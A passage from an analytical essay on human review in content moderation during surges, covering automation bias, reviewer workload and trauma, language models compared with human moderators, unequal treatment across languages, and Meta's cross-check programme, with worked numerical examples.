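Appeals can't be used to answer that question, because Facebook had largely stopped offering them. EFF, a digital rights group, found that Instagram reported no appeals for the quarter. Instagram restored only 70 posts it had removed as terrorist content, compared with 690 in the quarter before. Facebook, however, restored 533,000 such posts without an appeal, about 6% of those it had acted on. Rosen told reporters that staff looked for patterns in users' disagreements and restored posts where appropriate (Facebook, *Press Call Transcript*, 2020), which may explain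 some of those restorations.

Neither company ran a controlled experiment, but YouTube's reviewers seem to have been preventing many wrongful removals, and Instagram's seem to have been essential for some of the most sensitive material. This supports the fifth premise for those kinds of cases, but not for human review in general.

Some emergency arrangements lasted. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that Facebook was still telling some users it couldn't review their reports because of high volume, more than three years after it started doing so.

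### Following the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. It lowers c, because the reviewer misses errors, but it can also lower f, because the reviewer leaves more correct decisions alone.

If reviewers accept half of the suggestions without looking and treat the rest as before, both c and f halve. The break-even point stays at 11.8%, but the gain at an error rate of 40% falls from 19.2 points to 9.6. The platform still pays for the reviewers' time and tells users that a person has looked at their case.

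The strength of the bias varies between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the positive results came from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing a task from their own job found much weaker effects or none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

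Professional moderators know their task, but during a surge they have to hurry, more like the online workers. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) tested how time pressure affected people assessing tissue images with advice from an AI system. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (following it completely), average reliance was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. Participants' confidence hardly changed. The difference is small and comes from medicine, so it is only weak evidence about moderation, but greater reliance would be a problem during an incident, when the algorithm may be faulty.

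Lai, Carton and colleagues cite a more worrying result by Chiang and Yin, who found that people relied on a model more when the cases differed from its training data, although the model performed worse on them. An incident full of new material would create these conditions.

One remedy is to hide the classifier's suggestion until the reviewer has made an initial decision. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that this order reduced overreliance in earlier research but slows people down. If it adds five seconds to a 30-second review, capacity falls by 14%, a large loss when the queue is already growing. A platform could use the slower method only for the cases where it trusts the classifier least.

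Good suggestions don't necessarily remove reviewers' own biases. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people moderated disputes between a stronger and a weaker party, and some of them saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI. The researchers had based these high-quality suggestions on real moderators' decisions, but the group that saw them still showed biases related to power.

### When reviewers disagree

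Reviewers can also disagree about the same post. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) cites research that found moderators of online communities disagreeing at "modest, but concerning rates". The system it describes uses a model to predict which cases moderators are likely to disagree about and sends those to a panel.

If each reviewer is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate from 15% to 6.1%. The gain would be smaller if reviewers misread the same unclear rule in the same way. A platform can save some work by calling a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, but this still takes an average of 2.3 reviews per case, so using panels for every case during a surge would more than halve capacity.

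Human reviewers can also make many mistakes in a short period. The Verge Today reports that Facebook's reviewers became temporarily less accurate on posts about drugs in early 2022, and that the company eventually restored 149,000 posts. Software can repeat a single human mistake many times. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes a political cartoon that someone had wrongly added to a bank of banned images. Meta's software kept removing copies, and despite successful appeals, Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

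### Deciding where to trust the model

People can also judge a model's reliability on whole groups of posts. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested a method in which, before a model goes into use, people write rules for when to trust it. For example, the platform might act on the model's prediction that a comment is toxic if the comment contains a particular insult. Anything outside the rules could go to a reviewer.

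The researchers recruited 240 online workers and gave half of them comments from Wikipedia, which resembled the model's training data. The other half got comments from Reddit, where the model was much less reliable. Even when the model acted only on predictions scored above 0.93, just 58% of the Reddit comments it flagged were toxic. Some participants saw the model's predictions, with or without explanations, while a control group wrote simple keyword rules without a model.

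On both sites, the participants' rules made the model more precise than it was alone. The combination also beat the simple keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was too weak to add much. Giving participants a list of the words the model relied on most led to slightly worse results on Reddit, apparently because they adopted common but imprecise words.

This method could save a lot of work in an incident, since one good rule covers thousands of posts. A reviewer might notice that the classifier still detects slurs reliably but misclassifies every post containing the name of a mosque. The platform could then keep automatic decisions for the slurs and send posts that name the mosque to human reviewers. But the Reddit result suggests that rules can't make up for a model that fails on most of the new material, and the experiment didn't test rules written in a hurry during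 a real event.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make a bad system harder to challenge. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs roughly as follows:

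1. These policies permit an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. People are often bad at this, because they accept wrong advice and override good advice.
3. The oversight therefore doesn't provide the protection that justified using the algorithm.
4. It still makes the algorithm look acceptable, and the person overseeing it may take the blame when it fails.

Green concludes that institutions should have to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

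The argument applies quite well to content moderation. A platform that gives reviewers 30 seconds to confirm a ban can say that a person reviewed the case. This may matter to users, since *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites earlier studies in which people considered decisions by human moderators, such as expert juries, more legitimate than AI decisions. The platform would gain that legitimacy even if its reviewers corrected no mistakes.

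One reply is that the second step is too general. The studies of experts found much less automation bias, and YouTube's reviewers reversed half of the removals that creators appealed in the spring of 2020. People can evidently catch a machine's errors when they have a reason to look for them.

Another objection is that Green was writing about governments, which can often choose not to use an algorithm. A platform with billions of posts can't have people make every decision, so removing ineffective reviewers could leave users with software alone. This objection is fair for ordinary moderation but less convincing during an incident, when a platform could also switch off a feature or hold posts back.

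The best reply is probably to accept his conclusion and measure the reviewers. A platform could mix 500 old cases with known answers into the queue, including 200 that the machine got wrong. If the true values of c and f are 60% and 8%, chance would typically move the estimates by about 3.5 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. The estimates would be accurate enough to detect a team that approves almost everything. The test wouldn't measure how well the team handles new material, so the platform would also need experts to recheck a sample of decisions from the incident itself.

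### The cost to reviewers

The net-gain formula leaves out the harm to reviewers from seeing graphic violence. Suppose a reviewer decides 400 cases in a shift and 5% of them, or 20 cases, contain graphic violence. If an attack raises the share to 40%, the reviewer sees 160 such cases, not counting overtime.

In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. These moderators were involved in legal action against Meta and a contractor and may not be typical, so their rate of illness can't be applied to all reviewers, but the number of serious cases is still alarming. EFF says many platforms rely on workers in poorer countries who have little job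 security or protection from trauma.

Harm to reviewers also limits how quickly a platform can expand its team. Rosen said in 2020 that people couldn't properly review very graphic material at home with their families around them, so Facebook brought a small number back to the office. A platform with 1,000 reviewers working from home may therefore have far fewer than 1,000 available to review footage of a massacre.

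Removing duplicates is the most obvious way to reduce exposure. Once a person has judged a video of a killing, nobody else should have to watch an identical copy. Platforms can also blur images, mute the sound or show pictures in greyscale until the reviewer needs more detail. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) found some emotional benefit from greyscale images. These measures can make details harder to see, so they may lower c in difficult cases.

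Rotating staff limits each person's exposure, but it means more people see the material. Breaks reduce review capacity when platforms most need it. Platforms should weigh these drawbacks when deciding which cases to review.

### Language models compared with people

Language models that can also read images are now good enough to take over some of this work. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with the system used by the social network Bluesky, which labels material such as pornography automatically and has people judge rudeness, intolerance and threats.

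The researchers labelled 4,000 posts themselves and measured performance by the F₁ score. This combines precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that get flagged:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system scored 0.22. This large gap is based on only 27 posts that broke the rules, or 2.7% of the sample. Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 acceptable posts. Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none, so a platform that bans people automatically might prefer it.

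The comparison also didn't test models and people on the same posts. Bluesky's moderators may never have seen most of the posts their system missed, so the result is better evidence that models can find cases for review than that they decide cases better than reviewers.

By the net-gain formula, this distinction greatly affects how much reviewers would add. Of the random posts that Gemini flagged, 45% were acceptable, and reviewers with the rates used earlier would improve those decisions by 22.6 points. Of the posts it flagged from a set that Bluesky had already labelled, 12% were acceptable, and the same reviewers would improve the decisions by 0.2 points.

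*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compares a language model with human reviewers more directly. Judged against labels from policy experts, the model came within about 3.2% of the reviewers on accuracy and 0.5% on F₁. The researchers used the model to measure how common violations are, not to punish anyone. They test each combination of model and instructions before relying on it, and repeat the test as material and policies change.

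Using human labels as the right answers can favour people over models. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) had professional reviewers label 1,500 videos to test models for advertisers. A senior colleague checked many of the labels, but a model would lose a point for a right answer wherever a mistaken label remained.

Models have practical advantages in a surge because they can work through the night without trauma and a platform can give them new written instructions within minutes. In the Bluesky study, Google's open model Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with images a minute under the full policy. At that rate, two copies could handle the extra 5,000 cases an hour in the earlier surge example. Detailed instructions also roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, which brought their decisions closer to human judgement.

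Automated systems are likely to be weakest where reviewers are also scarce. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* cites a finding that training data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain errors, partly because companies hired too few speakers of those languages.

Models can also help reviewers without replacing them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that decide easy cases and, for hard ones, point reviewers to the relevant rule or explain the considerations. This could raise c by saving reviewers time, but it could also worsen automation bias, because a fluent explanation may persuade a tired reviewer even when it is wrong.

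### When the first reviewer is also a model

In January 2025, Meta said it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some content before taking action. In its integrity report that May, it claimed that the models were performing better than people in some policy areas and said it was using them to remove posts from review queues when the posts were very unlikely to break a rule. Meta published no error rates that would let outsiders check the performance claim.

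TikTok cut several hundred jobs in Malaysia in October 2024 as it moved towards automated moderation. In August 2025, it put several hundred more jobs at risk in London, planning to use more AI and to move some of the remaining work to other offices and contractors. It said that automation already handled more than 85% of removals, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those removals were correct.

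As with automated checks before recommendation, a second model adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. Simply replacing the first model's decisions with the second's gains nothing, because the error rate is still 10%. The platform can do better by sending people the cases on which the models disagree. With the same reviewers as before, the results would be:

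| Cases both models get wrong | Cases they disagree on | Net gain from human review of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 18% | 4.7 points |
| 6% | 8% | 2.1 points |
| 9% | 2% | 0.5 points |

In the last row, nine in ten of the first model's errors never reach a person. The reviewers have very little to do, and the platform might mistake this for proof that the models are working well. Majumdar and colleagues found that models from different companies usually gave a post the same label, but that shared label can be wrong.

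A fallback that uses only models can still be useful, but the platform needs another way to find out when both models are wrong. People can check a random sample that includes cases where the models agree, write new instructions when the meaning of a phrase changes, and decide which groups of posts the models should stop handling.

That requires the platform to keep enough people. The team in the earlier example can decide 10,000 cases an hour and normally receives 9,000. Suppose a model takes over 7,000 of these, and the platform cuts the team's capacity to 2,200 an hour for the remaining 2,000. If an incident then makes the platform stop trusting the model on half of its cases, the team receives 5,500 cases an hour, even though users are posting no more than usual. After eight hours the backlog is 26,400 cases. Once the incident ends, the team has only 200 decisions an hour to spare, so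 it needs another five and a half days to clear the backlog.

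## Who gets reviewed and who waits

When a backlog takes days to clear, some users wait much longer than others. How long they wait may depend on the language they write in, the country they live in or how famous they are. The sixth premise of the argument for the fallback is that the delays and mistakes are distributed fairly.

A platform can share out four things unfairly between groups of users:

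- Wrongful flags, measured by the share of a group's acceptable posts that the system flags.
- Access to a human, or the share of the group's flagged cases that a person decides.
- Waiting time before that decision.
- The quality of the review, meaning how often the reviewer gets it right.

Improving one of these for a group often worsens another, because they all depend on the same limited supply of reviewers.

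### Two languages in one surge

Suppose two language communities, A and B, each produce 1,000 flagged cases an hour. The platform's reviewers can decide 1,000 an hour in A but only 250 in B. After eight hours, A has no backlog. B has 8 × 750 = 6,000 cases waiting, and the newest will wait 6,000/250 = 24 hours. The average wait for all cases flagged in those eight hours, across both languages, is six hours, so a platform that published only that average would hide most of the problem.

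Suppose the classifier is wrong about 20% of flagged posts in both languages. Then 1,200 of the 6,000 posts waiting in B are acceptable. A recommendation hold keeps those 1,200 out of strangers' feeds for up to a day. If the platform leaves flagged posts up instead, the other 4,800 keep circulating, mostly among other speakers of B. At Facebook's half-life of 105 minutes, a post that waits a day gets nearly all its views before anyone reviews it. B's speakers therefore suffer one harm or the other, depending on the interim treatment, while A's speakers largely avoid both.

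The platform could shorten B's wait by having some of A's reviewers work from translations, or by letting the classifier's decision stand when a case has waited four hours. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reviewers who read the language correct 60% of the classifier's errors and wrongly change 8% of its correct decisions. Suppose also that reviewers working from a translation correct 40% of the errors and wrongly change 15% of the correct decisions.

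| Arrangement | Wait in A at hour 8 | Wait in B at hour 8 | B's cases that reach a person | Errors in B's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team reviews its own language | None | 24 hours | All, eventually | 14.4% |
| A's team gives B 375 decisions an hour, using translation | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours | All, eventually | 20.2% |
| B's cases time out after 4 hours | None | At most 4 hours | 25% once the queue is full | 18.6% |

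Translation makes the waits equal, but B's decisions are slightly worse than if the classifier had made them all by itself. The time limit leaves most of B's speakers without a human decision. The platform could also raise B's thresholds until the classifier flags only 250 cases an hour. Every flagged case would then get a prompt review, but up to 600 violating posts an hour would go unflagged, and B's speakers would see most of those too.

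Hiring reviewers for each language beforehand works much better. If the platform had divided the same 1,250 decisions an hour equally between people who read A and people who read B, both waits would be 4.8 hours and the quality of review wouldn't suffer. The average wait would fall from six hours to 2.4. But A's speakers would be worse off than before, and if A brings in most of the advertising revenue, the platform has a commercial reason to keep its current staffing.

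### When a model passes on its hard cases

In the example, the classifier was equally accurate in both languages. When its accuracy differs between them, letting it pass uncertain cases to people can widen the gap between groups.

A selective classifier gives each item a prediction and a confidence score, and abstains if the score is too low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects different groups in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Their summary for the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so the model may learn to detect drains instead. It would then clear patients who have fluid but no drain, and who still need treatment, with high confidence. Sending low-confidence cases to human review wouldn't help these patients because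 their scores would be too high to trigger it.

The researchers raised the confidence threshold on five datasets and tracked the accuracy of the predictions the model still made. Average accuracy rose reliably, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell on one dataset, which involved hair colour in photographs of celebrities. On three others, including one of toxic online comments, that group's accuracy sometimes fell and never rose by more than ten points until the model was deciding very few cases.

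Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Abstaining removes the predictions with margins near zero and keeps both extremes, the confidently right and the confidently wrong. For bell curves and many similar distributions, a higher threshold steadily raises accuracy if the model was right at least half of the time to begin with. Otherwise it steadily lowers accuracy. Here are three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, for a model that abstains between −1 and 1:

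| Average margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy on cases the model keeps | Cases passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 67% |

A moderation classifier might treat a slur as a sign of abuse, even though members of a minority also use the word among themselves. If it labels every post containing the word as abusive with high confidence, none of those posts reaches a reviewer.

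These accuracy figures leave out the cases that people decide. If reviewers get all of those right, total mistakes fall from 60 per 100 cases to 23 in the bottom group, and from 16 to 2 in the top group. Both groups improve, and the difference between them shrinks from 44 mistakes to about 20, but the bottom group's error rate rises from less than four times the top group's to about ten times. Deferral therefore makes the system fairer by the difference in error rates but less fair by their ratio.

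The bottom group also needs more reviews, 67 per 100 cases compared with 48. If its members write in language B, there may be no one to review their cases.

Jones and colleagues tested one remedy, training the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it serves worst. When the groups start with similar accuracy, abstaining helps them at roughly the same rate. But the engineers have to know the groups in advance and label every training example by group. A platform usually knows what language a post is in, but it may not know the writer's dialect or religion.

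Lee et al. (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proposed a different condition. Sufficiency means that once the model has extracted its features from an item, knowing the group adds nothing to the estimate of the right label:

I(Y; D | Φ(X)) = 0

Here Y is the correct label, D the group, Φ(X) the features the model has learned, and I the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information D adds about Y beyond those features. The researchers proved that under this condition, abstaining improves performance for every group. Their training method penalises an upper bound on I, and they tested it on four datasets, including the toxic comments.

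For a platform, sufficiency roughly means that a given score carries the same chance of a violation in every language. Even then, speakers of one language can be wrongly flagged more often than speakers of another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts in language A break the rules, and 200 of 1,000 in language B. In both languages the system catches 80% of violations, and 80% of its flags are right. It wrongly flags 20 of A's 900 acceptable posts (2.2%) and 40 of B's 800 (5%). A speaker of B who follows the rules is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one of A, even though flags are equally reliable in both languages.

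### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

When fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR published the review, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, in September 2022.

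It concluded that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its automated screening was much heavier on one side of the conflict. Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. In one case, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. As a result, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, from search results.

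BSR found that Meta's policies and practices had biased effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but it found no intentional bias. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier, which would reduce the difference in flags between Arabic and Hebrew content. The classifier would also send more cases to Hebrew reviewers, which could lengthen their queue unless Meta hired more of them. In October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold for hiding comments from the Palestinian territories, which widened the difference.

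Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate in each official EU language. In its first report, in autumn 2023, X listed more than 2,200 people for English, 81 for German and one for Polish. The Commission said in May 2024 that, according to X's next report, the company had almost 20% fewer moderators and covered seven EU languages, down from 11.

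One full-time reviewer works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if a riot starts at a random moment, there is a roughly three-in-four chance that a language with one reviewer has nobody on duty. Reviewer headcounts are hard to compare across languages without the number of flagged cases in each, and a reviewer can judge some images without reading anything.

### Whose posts Meta checked twice

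Cross-check is a Meta programme that gives some posts extra human review before the company removes them. It became widely known in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from the former employee Frances Haugen. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, explains how the programme worked.

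At the time, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day, so some kind of second check made sense. Cross-check had two routes:

| | Early Response Secondary Review | General Secondary Review |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | People and organisations on Meta's lists | Anyone whose post a ranking algorithm selected |
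| Was a human review guaranteed? | Yes | No, it depended on spare capacity |
| While the post waited | It stayed up | It stayed up |
| If no reviewer was free | It stayed up until someone was | After two to four days, Meta applied the original decision |
| Share of first decisions overturned | 30–90%, depending on the period | 70–80% |

The lists included governments, news organisations, businesses, celebrities, and users whom Meta had often punished by mistake. Meta chose accounts partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with the complaint if it made a mistake. A single employee could add an account, and nobody had to review the decision.

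A listed user's post could go through five reviews. After the first decision, a regional team looked at it, then a central "Early Response Team", then that team together with policy, legal and communications staff, and in rare cases senior leadership. As soon as anyone found the post acceptable, the process stopped and the post stayed up.

This stopping rule strongly favours the user. Suppose a post gets two extra reviews, and each reviewer is independently wrong 10% of the time. An acceptable post comes down only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time, while a violating post stays up if either is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err in this direction for cross-checked posts because of the "perception of censorship".

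The delays were long. The average time to a final decision for listed users was more than five days, about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. (The overall average is hard to square with the American one, so they may cover different periods.)

A longer wait for review can benefit a user whose post breaks the rules, because more people see the post. This also increases the harm to the people it affects. The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and according to an internal review cited by *The Guardian*, people viewed them 56 million times before Meta took them down. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. It told the Oversight Board that removing the posts was the only penalty, although it would normally have disabled the account.

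When there were too few reviewers, listed users' violating posts stayed up for longer. Other users' cases timed out and the original decisions took effect, so these users lost posts that a reviewer would probably have cleared.

The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. That is about seven times the rate per user in the rest of the world. The two countries were also Meta's most lucrative markets, with revenue per person about 12 times that of Asia-Pacific.

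Review quality was also uneven. The Early Response Team could apply exceptions that ordinary reviewers couldn't, such as leaving up a newsworthy post, but it had no language or regional expertise and relied on translations. Only about 0.01% of the content that Meta identified as breaking its rules reached reviewers with these powers through cross-check. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

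Together with BSR's findings, this is strong evidence that the sixth premise was false for Meta in 2021 and 2022. The delays occurred in a standing programme, not an emergency, but a fallback that used the same lists and reviewers would have had the same problem.

### Should some speakers get extra review?

There is a good argument for giving some people more protection than others. A reporter who covers armed groups has to name and quote them, so a classifier will flag her work far more often than most people's. If she publishes 100 posts a month and the classifier wrongly removes 5% of them, she gets five undeserved penalties a month and may soon lose her account. If a user posts as often about gardening and the classifier wrongly removes 0.1% of those posts, he gets one every ten months. Treating them identically leaves the reporter much worse off. A second review that catches 80% of the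 mistakes would reduce her five penalties to one.

Audience size also matters. If a platform wrongly removes a health ministry's warning during a flood, millions of people may miss it. Opponents can also organise mass reports against a prominent dissident, and a human check before removal would make that tactic less effective.

A large audience is a reason to review prominent users' posts quickly, but not to leave them up for 12 days, because a violating post from a famous account also reaches more people. A platform could keep the extra review and still hide the most severe material in the meantime, as the Oversight Board recommended.

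Lists also take reviewers away from everyone else. Meta's regional teams had to review listed users' posts first, and posts selected by the algorithm got whatever capacity remained. At an overturn rate of 75%, 1,000 reviews of the algorithm's selections would have prevented 750 removals, compared with 300 for listed users when their rate was 30%. These aren't exact counts of mistakes avoided, because some of the overturned decisions may have been right, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Meta was often reviewing the wrong posts.

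The people with the strongest claim to review may be the least likely to get on a list for it. Meta had a team to enrol government officials, but no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists and human rights defenders in a country should qualify.

Without the lists, the algorithm would have to use content to decide which posts get priority. That requires detecting sensitive topics, and the Board worried that the algorithm would do this poorly in less widely spoken languages. A list of trusted local reporters doesn't depend on this detection. Lists are probably most useful where the classifiers are weakest, but Meta's were distributed in nearly the opposite way.

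### What Meta agreed to change

Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 numbered recommendations in full and 15 in part. It declined five and said it was assessing one.

It promised to eliminate the backlog for listed users, set target review times and make contingency plans for surges. It also said it already removed some extremely severe content while review was pending, and would look at further options for the rest. In a surge, it might apply the other route's time limit to listed users too. That would end one of their privileges, but also remove some acceptable posts from journalists without a second look.

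Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly or let people apply to join, arguing that this would attract hackers and people trying to game the system. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts get while they wait for extra review. That figure would most directly measure the harm the delays cause, and it is hard to see how publishing a total would help anyone game the system.

The Board suggested that if reviewers rarely overturn decisions in a particular language or policy area, Meta should act on such posts sooner. Meta said it would look for ways to speed up reviews but wouldn't base current decisions on past overturn rates, because that would presume a violation before anyone had reviewed the post.

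Overturn rates are also low when reviewers miss the classifier's mistakes, as they may in a language they read poorly. If the platform acted faster because of those low rates, it would punish speakers of that language for its own poor staffing.

Meta renamed the list-based route Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. Its page of responses to recommendations, last updated that October, lists its commitments, while its quarterly updates cover progress. Even when Meta accepts a recommendation "fully", the commitment can be quite modest. For example, it committed to "evaluate possible solutions" for giving outside researchers access to data about the programme.

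### Political balance and Ofcom's proposal

Review can also be unfair to some political opinions. In July 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom proposed a way to check for this in *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026). The largest services would review the appeals they uphold about "content of democratic importance" to find out whether they enforce their rules more strictly against some political views than others.

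The proposal covers Category 1 services. According to *Ofcom's Additional Duties for Category 1 Services* on WiredGov, these have a recommender system and at least 34 million UK users, or 7 million if users can also forward content. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X are on the register. The consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and final decisions are due in 2027.

Upheld appeals are a sensible place to start checking for bias, because the platform has already admitted those mistakes. But like other appeal statistics, they can be misleading. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts by supporters of each of two parties, and is wrong about 5% of the first party's and 10% of the second's. If the first party's supporters appeal 20% of their wrongful removals, but the second's appeal only 10% because they distrust the platform, it upholds 100 appeals from each side. The totals match,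 although the second party's supporters suffered twice as many mistakes. An organised campaign of appeals could also make a neutral system look biased.

The same package would create something close to cross-check for the press. The Online Safety Act requires Category 1 services, with some exceptions, to notify a recognised news publisher and let it respond before they act against its content. Ofcom has drafted guidance on this and also proposes a dedicated, faster complaints procedure for journalistic content. Unlike Meta's lists, these protections have a public legal basis. The cases they cover will still compete with others for reviewers during an incident, and an eyewitness with a phone may find it harder than a newspaper to show that a post counts as journalism.

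To test for political bias more directly, a platform could take a few hundred posts, swap the names of the parties, and put both versions through its classifiers and reviewers. Different reviewers would have to see each version so that they didn't notice the swap. The test wouldn't require recording anyone's politics, but it would miss bias that comes from one side reporting the other more often.
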